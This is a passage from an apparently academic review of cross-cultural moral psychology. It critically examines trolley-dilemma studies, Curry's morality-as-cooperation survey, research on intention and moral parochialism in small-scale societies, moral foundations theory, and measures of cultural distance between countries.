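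Bago and colleagues tested whether two findings from the United States hold elsewhere. The first is that people object more to a sacrifice if it takes personal force, such as a push. They found this effect in all three of their groups of countries, which they labeled Western, Eastern and Southern. The second is that personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. They confirmed this interaction in the Western group, but in the Eastern and Southern groups the result depended on which participants they excluded. The Waikato notice presents the judgments as free of cultural variation, which goes further than these results support.

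Excluding participants who already knew the trolley problem greatly reduced the sample. In the experiment on force and intention, 9,844 people remained for the trolley dilemma when the researchers kept those participants, but only 3,984 when they excluded them. The smaller sample averages fewer than 90 people per country.

Together, the two trolley studies make a strong case that populations nearly everywhere rank certain acts in the same order. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that in the study by Bago and colleagues, participants in all 45 countries accepted the sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case. The reason is unsettled. Awad and colleagues thought that an ordering found in every country probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*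 objects that they had no direct evidence for this, and a norm against pushing people to their deaths could also be found in every country.

The nine-point scale, unlike the Moral Machine's two buttons, lets people take a middle position. However, the published results compare average ratings, which cannot show how many people chose a middle position.

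## Whether every society praises the same kinds of cooperation

The trolley studies compared how people in many countries judge a few unusual killings. Anthropologists have recorded much more of moral life, including whom people admire, what they owe their relatives and when they may take what someone else has. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) examined such records for 60 societies and found seven kinds of cooperation that people praised almost without exception. The records contain no society that generally condemns any of the seven, but they do not show how many people in each society agree, or which value comes first when two conflict. They therefore support a narrower conclusion than Curry's statement, in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2019), that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

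### From a game to a moral rule

Curry's theory, *morality-as-cooperation*, holds that morality is a collection of evolved and invented solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It borrows from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Curry and his coauthors identify seven problems that are *non-zero-sum*, meaning that both sides can come out ahead, and predict that people everywhere will consider the solutions morally good.

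| Problem | Behavior that solves it |
|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so helping them can spread one's own | Helping kin |
| People gain by acting together but must settle on how | Helping one's group |
| Someone may accept a favor and give nothing back | Reciprocating, which includes revenge |
| Rivals would both suffer in a fight, so they display their strength instead | Being brave |
| The weaker rival needs a way to back down | Deferring to superiors |
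| Rivals want something they can split | Dividing the disputed resource |
| Rivals want something one of them already holds | Respecting prior possession |

The last of these illustrates the argument. Suppose two people want the same object, which is worth 4 points. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the object or lose 10 points through injury, so each averages −3. If only one is willing to fight, that person gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither is, they share the object and get 2 each. Peaceable people would average 2 points among themselves, but an aggressor among them would get 4 every time, so aggression would spread.

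Now suppose everyone follows the rule of fighting for what they already hold and yielding what someone else holds. Nobody fights, and people who are the holder half the time average 2. Someone who always fights gets 4 as the holder and −3 as the newcomer, an average of 0.5. Someone who never fights gets 2 as the holder and 0 as the newcomer, an average of 1. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, so it can last.

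The mathematics does not show that people will also call the rule right and call breaking it theft. That is a further prediction about human psychology. The model also does not fully determine the content of the rule, because a rule that holders must always yield to newcomers would be just as stable in the model.

### Sixty societies in the archive

To test the prediction, Curry and his coauthors used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of how a people lives) that specialists have indexed paragraph by paragraph. The 60 societies are a stratified random sample from six world regions, drawn this way partly because neighboring cultures are not independent data points. Each society has at least 1,200 pages in the archive and was studied by at least one trained ethnographer who lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers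 searched for material on ethics and norms and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

Two of the authors read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Their initial agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For dividing resources it was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted any praise of sharing, even when there was no dispute to settle. The three then discussed their differences until they resolved them all.

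This left 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behavior was considered good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admire open theft because it shows dominance and fearlessness. In seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, respect for property counts as good.

The coding rules made a favorable result somewhat easier to get. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The codebook also defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society could admire raids on its neighbors without contradicting the theory. The coders found evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, leaving 156 of the 420 combinations of society and value blank. Curry and his coauthors reasonably attribute many of the blanks to thin records, since they found more values where the archive had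 more paragraphs, but the prediction is still untested wherever there is a blank.

### A dictionary applied to 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They and several colleagues listed terms for honoring or violating each value, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness. They expanded the lists with a database of related English words and removed false matches. A program calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics came from each list. They used the hand-coded paragraphs from the original 60 societies to convert these percentages into a prediction of whether each value was present.

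| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, by dictionary | 196 others, by dictionary | All 256, by dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 47 (78%) | 88% | 78% | 80% |
| Group | 44 (73%) | 95% | 88% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 43 (72%) | 88% | 69% | 74% |
| Bravery | 32 (53%) | 92% | 78% | 81% |
| Deference | 35 (58%) | 92% | 81% | 84% |
| Fairness | 9 (15%) | 58% | 43% | 47% |
| Property | 54 (90%) | 85% | 76% | 78% |

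With this dictionary, the program overcounts. Human coders found family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs used for checking. The program flagged 579, only 110 of which the coders had also identified. Part of the increase for bravery comes from a broader definition that includes generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overcounts by about as much in the other 196 societies, since word frequencies there are similar, and that the true figures there are therefore close to those for the original 60. They may be right, but the program's figures for the other societies are lower than for the original 60 on all seven values, by 7 to 19 percentage points.

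A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the program cannot distinguish praise from blame. It would give "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score. The 2024 study therefore shows that ethnographers writing about ethics bring up these subjects in most societies, but it does not repeat the test that produced 961 favorable observations out of 962.

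The passages that the researchers read themselves are more revealing. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another reported that Pashtun adults in northern Pakistan encourage children to steal from other houses, as a sign of self-reliance. Two ethnographers contradict each other about the Navajo. One wrote that every debt must be repaid, and the other that there is no moral obligation to return a favor. One of them may have been wrong, or they may have talked to Navajo who disagreed with each other. A single entry for each society and value cannot record such a disagreement.

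### Seven values and 5,040 ways to rank them

The hand-coded study provides evidence about the shape of moral judgment across societies, taking one value at a time. If there were a second peak of societies that despise courage or think it wrong to help relatives, the study's sample of 60 well-documented societies from around the world would probably have included one. The study is therefore good evidence against the view, which Curry and his coauthors trace to John Locke, that for every moral principle there is some society that rejects it.

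The study provides much less evidence about individuals. An ethnographer who writes that the Bemba of Zambia deeply respect their elders is describing a general norm, and might write the same sentence whether 5 or 40 percent of the Bemba privately disagreed.

It also provides little evidence about priorities. A woman might put kin first, followed by group, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fairness and finally property, while her neighbor ranks them in the opposite order. Both consider all seven good, so the coders would have recorded the same thing for each person. But the two would disagree about which value should give way in every one of the 21 possible pairs. For example, if each had a brother who stole a goat, the woman would put kin before property and hide her brother, while the neighbor would report his.

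People who unanimously approve of all seven values can still rank them differently, and there are 7! = 5,040 possible orders. In one population, nearly everyone might have an order close to the woman's, which would make one peak. In another, half the people might share her order and half the neighbor's, which would make two. In a third, all 5,040 orders might be equally common, so opinion would split evenly on every pair of values and no order would be typical. In some populations, majority preferences can even form a circle, with kin above group, group above property and property above kin.

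Besides the Chuuk case, the coders came across 18 passages in the archive in which two of the values conflicted, half of them about family against group. They could not measure how people resolved these conflicts, but their impression was that societies differ. Family seemed to come before group in some societies and after it in others, and some seemed to insist on revenge where others put group solidarity first. The theory predicts such differences, because people who face different problems of cooperation should have different priorities.

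People can also differ within one tradition. In a comment published with the 2019 paper, the philosopher David Wong points out that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi wanted sons to follow righteousness over their fathers when the two conflict. Wong doubts that every such conflict has a single correct resolution, and finds pluralism more plausible than either strict universalism or extreme relativism.

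*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) found a similar pattern in everyday behavior across 90 societies. The societies agreed strongly on which behaviors, in which situations, seem vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, but differed in how much these concerns mattered morally. Those with a more individualistic morality were more tolerant of vulgarity and stricter about inconsiderateness.

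### What the theory leaves out

Three other comments accompanied the 2019 paper, including one by the economist Herbert Gintis and one by the psychologist Paul Bloom. Gintis welcomed the results as support for his own work on the evolution of cooperation. Bloom considered them valuable but asked what could prove the theory wrong, and whether utilitarians who deny that kinship has special moral weight, or anarchists who reject deference to superiors, would count as counterexamples. He also objected that evidence that people moralize cooperation does not show that they moralize only cooperation. People everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and condemning a man for having sex with a pig has little to do with how well he cooperates.

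The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that many moral rules either have nothing to do with cooperation or make everyone worse off. Their examples included the Indian taboo on killing cows and the trolley problem, which they cited as a case where people forbid a sacrifice that would save more lives. The trolley problem supports their argument less than it seems to, because most respondents in the 42-country study accepted the sacrifice when it required only flipping a switch.

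In another of their examples, one player in an experiment did three times as much work as the other and then divided their joint earnings. Both players valued fairness, but the one who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. People can therefore disagree about what a value requires as well as how it ranks against other values, and a coder who records only that they praise fairness will miss both kinds of disagreement.

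In their reply, Curry and his coauthors suggested that much of sexual morality may turn out to be cooperation about sex. Infidelity, for example, breaks an exchange, and "poaching" someone's partner resembles theft. Killing cows may be taboo because Hindus regard the cow as a mother, or because the taboo marks group membership. These readings are possible, but they also strengthen Bloom's question, because with seven values, any of which may override another, it is hard to think of a taboo that would fit none of them.

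According to the reply, the survey looked for views like those of the utilitarians and anarchists and found none, so they are probably outliers, perhaps "the tail ends of normally distributed moral beliefs", which would mean a single peak. But ethnographers mostly describe a community's prevailing norms, so the absence of dissenters from their books is weak evidence about how many there are.

### Ratings from individuals

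*Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) introduces a questionnaire to measure the seven values in individuals. In one part, participants rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone kept a thing that didn't belong to them are when deciding what is right or wrong. In the other, they rate their agreement with statements such as "You should always put the interests of your family first". Both parts use a scale from 0 to 100.

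Among 1,392 British adults, the average relevance ratings of the seven values ranged from 54 for deference to 67 for family, with standard deviations of 18 or 19. The answers formed seven *factors*, which are dimensions along which people differ, like height and weight, rather than types of people. Among 469 Americans in a second sample, the relevance ratings again formed seven factors, but the agreement ratings formed only five. One of the theory's predictions also failed. British participants rated purity as morally relevant on the questionnaire of a rival theory, moral foundations theory, although purity is not one of the seven kinds of cooperation.

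In a rough check for multiple peaks using the published British figures, the fourteen scores (seven values, each measured in two ways) have bimodality coefficients between 0.31 and 0.44, well below the 0.555 threshold that suggests bimodality. However, the researchers had pretested their questions to identify heavily skewed or bimodal ones, so the questions most likely to divide people may have been dropped before the final version. Each score is also an average of three answers, which tends to make middle scores more common. And since participants rate each value separately, someone can give 90 to both family and group without showing which matters more to them.

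Researchers have since translated the questionnaire for use in several countries. Nejat and Hazrati (2025), in *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, found that the Persian relevance questions measured each value with acceptable consistency. *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil*, whose first study had 223 participants, compared the relevance part with the American sample and found *measurement invariance*, which means that the questions relate to the underlying values in the same way in both countries. The two countries' scores can therefore be compared, though they may still differ. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab at Oxford lists among its current projects a study of how these values vary across cultures.

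### What people list when nobody suggests the answers

A questionnaire can only measure the values its designers included. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018) instead asked roughly 650 people in eight communities to name up to five behaviors that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone bad. This method also works where people do not read or the language has no word for "moral".

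The researchers scored each answer by how often and how early people gave it. An item in position *k* on a list of *n* items gets (*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n* points, so if honesty is second on a list of four, it gets 0.75. An item scores 0 for each person who did not mention it, and its *salience* is its average score across everyone. Apart from general answers such as "a good heart", the most salient marks of a good person were generosity, helpfulness and honesty. Those of a bad person were theft, dishonesty and violence, followed by drug and alcohol use.

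| Community | Most salient in a good person | Most salient in a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza foragers, Tanzania | Loving | Murder |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Hospitable | Theft |
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Generous | Theft |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church | Theft |
| Lovu, Fiji (Indo-Fijians) | Honest | Theft |
| Mauritius (Indo-Mauritians) | Speaks well | Violence |
| Marajó, Brazil | Helpful | Ignorance or arrogance |
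| Tyva Republic, Russia | Honest | Dishonesty |

The lists partly support morality-as-cooperation. Theft, the most salient vice overall, violates one of the seven values, and Purzycki and colleagues count generosity and helpfulness as reciprocity. But they found no clear place in the theory for honesty, kindness or violence, and neither bravery nor helping kin is among the most salient answers.

Theft was the most common answer, but only 235 of the 650 people (36 percent) listed it. The others presumably also disapprove of theft but thought of something else first, so the lists show what comes to mind, and only indirectly what people value most.

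Communities differ most clearly on honesty. Among the 583 people who also took part in an experiment, 53 percent in Lovu listed it as a mark of a good person, compared with 1 percent in inland Tanna. But differences between the eight communities account for only about 18 percent of the variance in who listed honesty. The rest is among people within the same community, and some of it must be chance, since the same person might give a different list a week later.

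The lists have some connection with behavior. In the experiment, participants privately rolled a die for each of 30 coins to decide which of two cups it should go into, and could cheat to benefit themselves or their own community. Those who had listed honesty or dishonesty followed the rules slightly more often, although religious beliefs predicted honest play better.

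## Western samples and the role of intention in small-scale societies

Some researchers have asked foragers in Tanzania and villagers in Vanuatu what makes a person good, but psychologists usually collect their data far from such communities. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argued that scientists had drawn conclusions about all of humanity from people who are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). In Western studies, for example, people reliably judge a deliberate harm more harshly than an accidental one. When anthropologists told the same stories in ten societies, the difference between judgments of deliberate and accidental harm ranged from very large to almost nothing.

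### Two claims about Western samples

Henrich and his coauthors made two claims. The first is that behavioral scientists publish general statements about human psychology based on a narrow group of people, disproportionately American undergraduates. The second, based on a review of comparative research from across the behavioral sciences, is that these WEIRD participants are often outliers, for example in visual perception, cooperation and their sense of fairness. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) noted when their paper came out that the second claim is the more controversial one.

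Narrow sampling leaves researchers unable to tell whether their estimate of the center of human moral opinion is right, while an unusual sample makes the estimate wrong. Suppose they have sampled only a tenth of humanity, and these people give some act an average rating of 8 out of 10. If nobody has asked the other nine tenths, their average *m* could be anything from 0 to 10, so the world average, 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × *m*, could be anywhere from 0.8 to 9.8. If comparative studies show that everyone else averages 5, the world average is 5.3, and the estimate of 8 is 2.7 points too high. Recruiting more people from the same tenth solves neither problem, and the same is true of the small pools of people who rate AI systems' answers.

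However, a population can be unusual without forming a separate peak. Westerners could differ from everyone else on average and still belong to a single broad distribution, as men and women do in height.

A student sample can also give a wrong estimate of where moral judgment centers in its own country. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review research on when people consider a wrongdoer's intentions. They report that adults aged roughly 60 to 90 condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do, so studies of undergraduates will tend to overstate how forgiving a country's people are of accidents.

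### The stolen bag and the poisoned well

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) collected judgments from 322 people in ten societies for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Eight of the societies were small and traditional: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Martu of Australia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, the Yasawa islanders of Fiji, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Tsimane of Bolivia. The other two were Western: Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa in western Ukraine.

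Each participant heard four stories, one each about a man hitting someone, poisoning the community's water, taking another person's bag, and eating a taboo food. Each story came in one of four versions. In one version the man acted deliberately, and in another he acted by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for his own. The other two left his intention open but gave him a motive either for the act (he sees that the bag contains valuables) or against it (he sees that it contains nothing of value). Participants rated how bad the act was, how much the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him, each on a five-point scale.

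The three ratings were closely correlated. The stated intentions and the motives also had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them into a single contrast between high and low intent. Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five. For instance, if half the participants rated the accidental version as at least "bad", about 83 percent would rate the deliberate version that way.

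Societies differed widely around this average. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not statistically significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. The Hadza also gave intention little or no weight when judging theft and poisoning, although participants across the ten societies considered these the two most harmful acts.

The effect of intention also depended on the act. High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for the food taboo. Societies differed most in the weight they gave to intention for theft, with about three times as much variation as for poisoning or hitting, and practically none for the food taboo. Much of the overall difference between societies therefore comes from the theft scenario, a single story about a bag.

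In another set of stories, a man hits someone deliberately but may have an excuse. The societies agreed more about these stories. Nearly all of them treated self-defense and necessity (hitting someone to get at a bucket and put out a fire) as strong excuses, and both softened the judgment even on Yasawa. No society excused the man when he hit a weak person to toughen him up, sincerely believing this was praiseworthy. The societies disagreed about insanity and honest mistakes (the man thinks he is breaking up a fight, but the fighters are only playing). Both were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa and no excuse on Yasawa.

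Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society consider a wrongdoer's reasons in some circumstances, but the importance of intention is not universal. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* objects that this contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a tendency to consider intentions could be universal and still take different forms in different cultures.

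### Ten societies: groups or a gradient?

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, reanalyzed the data and expressed the effect of intent in standard deviations of harshness. The effect was 1.80 in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles, 0.85 among the Sursurunga and 0.08 on Yasawa. The Himba were close to Yasawa, and the remaining societies fell in between. The societies appear to form a gradient, with the two Western ones at one end.

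Ten societies are too few to settle the matter, though. If ten points are scattered uniformly at random along a line, the widest gap between neighbors averages 31 percent of the distance from the lowest to the highest. Here that would be about 0.54 standard deviations, wide enough to look like a boundary between two groups. Each society's effect also has a margin of error of very roughly ±0.35, because it comes from only about 64 judgments of high-intent acts and 64 of low-intent acts. Two societies with neighboring effects would have to differ by about half a standard deviation before chance became an unlikely explanation.

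The choice of societies also matters. Barrett and colleagues selected eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, but none of the large non-Western countries where most people live. China, India or Nigeria might fill any gap between the Western societies and the rest. Curtin and colleagues cite research in which people in Japan gave intentions less weight than Americans did, as we would expect if the weight given to intentions varied along a gradient.

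To explain the differences, Curtin and colleagues also proposed that where relatives largely determine whom a person lives with, works with and marries, there is less to gain from working out whether a potential partner means well. Judging by outcomes may also keep the peace, because people can argue endlessly about intentions. To test this, they asked an ethnographer from each site about nine practices, including cousin marriage, clans and shared ownership of land, and combined the answers into an index of *kinship intensity*. The higher a society scored, the less intention mattered in judgments of theft, hitting and poisoning.

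The evidence for this kinship explanation is weaker than the published p-values (below 0.001) suggest. The statistical model lets societies differ in overall harshness, but it lets the weight they give to intention vary only with kinship. It therefore treats more than a thousand judgments as evidence about kinship, although the kinship index takes only ten values. The Sursurunga and Yasawa have the most intensive kinship of the ten societies, yet the effect of intention is 0.85 standard deviations among the Sursurunga and 0.08 among the Yasawa. Curtin and colleagues describe both as judging deliberate and accidental harms similarly harshly, but 0.85 is a large difference. A sloping line through ten points also wouldn't rule out distinct groups of societies, because two clusters can produce a slope as well as a gradient can.

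They also searched the ethnographic archive that Curry used for his survey of cooperation, looking for *strict liability*, the practice of punishing a harm in the same way whether or not anyone intended it. Only 38 of the 146 societies had enough information to classify. Strict liability was clearly present in 16, absent in 12 and intermediate in 10. These figures suggest that disregard for intention has been common, at least after a killing, since three quarters of the positive cases concerned killings. Because of the intermediate cases, the societies don't divide neatly into two opposed kinds.

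### Differences between societies and between situations

Barrett, who led the original study, argued five years later against reading it as a ranking of cultures. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) hold that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. Americans ignore them when a driver breaks a speed limit or a company compensates someone hurt by its truck. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) found that people in Madagascar believe incest brings catastrophe on a community even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident and on purpose.

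Barrett and Saxe also think the archive search exaggerated the extent of strict liability. Curtin and colleagues classified the Igbo of Nigeria as an intermediate case, but an ethnographer reports that the Igbo distinguish between murder and manslaughter. And people who seem to disagree about intention may instead disagree about the act. Where water is scarce, putting any substance into the shared supply may seem reckless, so a man who poisons it by mistake is still to blame for carelessness.

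Barrett and Saxe's statistical argument is less convincing. They note that the variance between societies in how they judged the four acts was about twice the variance in how much weight they gave to intention. But the larger figure measures how harshly each society judges each act overall, such as whether it considers theft worse than hitting, not how much intention matters. In the 2016 results, the variance in the weight of intention was nearly the same between societies (0.26), between acts (0.25), and for combinations of society and act (0.23). Knowing the society is therefore about as informative as knowing the act, and each leaves much of the variation unexplained.

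Neither analysis shows how much people within one society differ in the weight they give to intention. The published model estimates a separate effect for each society but not for each person, and no participant heard both a deliberate and an accidental version of the same act. On Yasawa, everyone might disregard intentions, or some people might excuse accidents while others condemn them more than deliberate harms.

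The data are more informative about overall harshness. In the stories about intentions, 57 percent of the variance in people's general harshness is between societies, excluding variation from one answer to the next. In the stories about excuses, the figure is only 19 percent, although the participants were largely the same. The share of variance between societies can therefore depend greatly on the questions asked. With this many societies, even a 57 percent share does not necessarily mean that the distribution of harshness has separate peaks.

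A second study on Yasawa, by Rita McNamara and colleagues, suggests that people's habits of moral judgment there are flexible. Barrett and Saxe report that indigenous islanders judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did, but that the islanders' judgments shifted more than the other groups' when the experimenters first directed participants' attention to thoughts. A review by Kupfer and colleagues also favors flexibility. It places moral judgments on a continuum from full reliance on mental states to almost none, and holds that people move along it depending on the benefits and drawbacks of working out what someone was thinking. If they are right, the weight a person gives to intention varies, and a survey that uses one story per act measures each participant at only one point on the continuum.

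### Wrongs committed long ago and far away

Several of the same researchers found much more agreement when they studied whether people condemn a wrong less if it happened elsewhere or in the past. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, predicted that people would. Condemning someone carries risks, such as making enemies, and most of the benefits, such as a good reputation among neighbors, come from condemning local and recent wrongs. The prediction conflicts with Turiel's account, in which people apply moral rules regardless of place, time or authority.

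Fessler and colleagues interviewed 237 adults in California, Storozhnitsa and five small-scale societies (the Tsimane, Shuar, Karo Batak, Sursurunga and Yasawa islanders). Participants heard seven stories about serious wrongs, including theft, rape, wife-beating and bribing a witness. They rated each act, then rated it again as if a local authority had said it was "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened far away in another society.

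Distance in time and in space made the acts seem less bad in all seven societies. An authority's approval had this effect in four societies, and the other three showed nonsignificant trends in the same direction. People in no society generally came to see the acts as acceptable. The reductions were largest in Storozhnitsa and smallest on Yasawa, with Californians in the middle. The American sample was therefore not an outlier on this question, and the two Western samples were not adjacent in the ranking.

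In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, using six of the stories and a nine-point scale. As they expected, the Koreans attributed the acts more to circumstances and less to the wrongdoer's character than the Americans did, and the difference was large. Yet the pattern of moral ratings was the same in both cities.

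| Average rating (1 = extremely bad, 9 = extremely good) | Los Angeles | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Here and now | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| With an authority's approval | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| Far away | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Long ago | 2.31 | 2.64 |

The largest gap between Seoul and Los Angeles is about 0.4 standard deviations, for wrongs committed far away. With two groups of similar size, a gap of that size accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in those ratings. The other 96 percent is among people in the same city.

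Both studies may overstate the common pattern because nearly everyone's first rating was close to the "extremely bad" end of the scale. If people answer a little differently each time, their later ratings can move mainly in the lenient direction. Fessler and colleagues added to this effect by analyzing only acts that the participant had initially rated as bad. Random variation alone would not explain why particular stories produced much larger reductions than others within the same society, but some of the overall reduction could come from the scale.

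People might also have reported what they thought those living in a distant place would say. Fessler and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because people often imagine that their ancestors had stricter morals, which would make past wrongs seem worse.

### Which moral concerns vary between nations

The studies of intention and distance examine how people judge particular acts, while *moral foundations theory* addresses the general concerns behind those judgments. Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain both the common features of morality and its variety. The original version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness protect individuals, and the other three hold groups together. Cultures build different rules on these foundations. Shweder found, for example, that Brahmins in India consider it immoral for a son to cut his hair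 or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death. This rule is based on purity and has no counterpart in most of the West.

The original questionnaire asks how relevant different considerations are to deciding what is right or wrong, and how far people agree with moral statements. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews its findings on cultural differences. In a 2011 comparison, participants from South, East and Southeast Asia cared more about loyalty and purity than Western participants did, but only very slightly more about care, fairness and authority. All the differences were small. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, and when two groups differ by that much, only 1 percent of the variance lies between them. Atari and colleagues note that differences within cultures, such as those between men and women or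 between political camps, could be larger. In the United States, conservatives repeatedly score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals score slightly higher on care and fairness.

The 2011 comparison, however, is weak evidence about people worldwide, because everyone in it had found an academic website and answered in English. Later researchers gave a short form of the questionnaire to people in 27 countries and found that its questions did not relate to the five foundations in the same way everywhere, so scores from different countries are not comparable. For example, if people in one country avoid the ends of the scale, pooling them with people from another could create or hide a peak in the distribution.

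Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a new questionnaire, tested it in 25 populations in local languages, and divided fairness into two foundations. *Equality* means that everyone gets the same treatment and share, and *proportionality* means that people get what their efforts or misdeeds deserve. Combining the two into a single fairness score can hide a split in moral opinion. If half of a population rated equality 5 out of 5 and proportionality 1, and the other half did the reverse, everyone would have a fairness score of 3, and the two opposed camps would appear to agree perfectly. Actual opinion is less divided than this, since Atari and colleagues emphasize that many people value both.

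The largest part of the project covered 3,902 people in 19 nations. It found that the new questionnaire was reliable and valid across cultures, and that the nations differed in how the six concerns fit together. A concern closely tied to the others in one population could be less influential elsewhere. Nations can therefore have similar average scores even though people's profiles are organized differently. With about 205 people per nation, the sample is too small to reveal a minor second peak within any one country.

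### Measuring cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, tried to replace the division between WEIRD and other societies with a measure of how much any two societies differ. They adapted the *fixation index* (F<sub>ST</sub>), which population geneticists use to measure how much two populations differ in their genes. Their version treats survey questions as genes and answers as gene variants. They used World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries.

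For each question, the measure compares two probabilities. *H*<sub>T</sub> is the chance that two people drawn from both countries combined give different answers, and *H*<sub>g</sub> is the chance that two people from the same country do:

cultural distance = (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>g</sub>) / *H*<sub>T</sub>

Suppose a third of one country and two thirds of an equally large country answer yes to a question. Half of the combined population says yes, so two random people disagree 50 percent of the time. Two people from the same country disagree 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 44.4 percent of the time. The distance between the countries is (0.500 − 0.444) / 0.500, or about 0.11. This is the between-group share of variance for two countries, and it ranges from 0, when the countries answer identically, to 1, when everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The overall distance is an average across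 questions.

The last column of the table shows what each distance would mean for a yes/no question that splits the two countries' combined population in half.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Equivalent shares saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 42% and 58% |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 40% and 60% |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 39% and 61% |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 37% and 63% |
| Japan | 0.115 | 33% and 67% |
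| Norway | 0.124 | 32% and 68% |
| China | 0.150 | 31% and 69% |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 26% and 74% |

Of the countries in the study, Egypt differs most from the United States, yet more than three quarters of the variation across the two is within each country.

Muthukrishna and colleagues designed the measure partly because averages can hide how opinions are distributed. Brazil and Turkey have nearly the same score on a well-known index of individualism, but Brazilians' beliefs vary more. The measure avoids this problem by comparing how common each answer is. But the researchers merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" to avoid mistaking differences in answering style for differences in belief, and this removes most of the detail that would reveal peaks on a graded question. The measure also takes questions one at a time, so it cannot detect groups that differ in how their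 answers combine. And because it covers many kinds of beliefs and habits, it is only a rough guide to distance in moral judgment.

### Is "WEIRD" too crude a category?

These distances support the objection that WEIRD is a crude binary. Norway is Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, yet it is further from the United States than Japan is, and much further than Brazil or Singapore. Countries also don't fall along a single scale from WEIRD to non-WEIRD. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102), but they are 0.261 apart, further than the United States is from Egypt.

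In the experiment on intentions, they mattered most in Storozhnitsa, which Barrett and colleagues describe as a traditional rural society. Wealth and industry are therefore unlikely to explain why it resembles Los Angeles. A shared legal or religious history might explain it, as might the weaker role of extended families in both places, but two Western sites are too few to tell these explanations apart.

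The usual reply is that WEIRD was meant as a warning about samples, not as a theory of two kinds of people. Henrich and his coauthors acknowledged in 2010 that WEIRD countries differ among themselves, and Henrich helped develop the measure of cultural distance. The objection also does not undermine the sampling claim, because a study of Californians is little evidence about the Himba whether or not Californians and Norwegians belong together. The claim that Westerners are unusual is more vulnerable to it, because that claim has to be established trait by trait. Western participants were at the extreme in how much weight they gave intention, but Californians were in the middle on moral parochialism.

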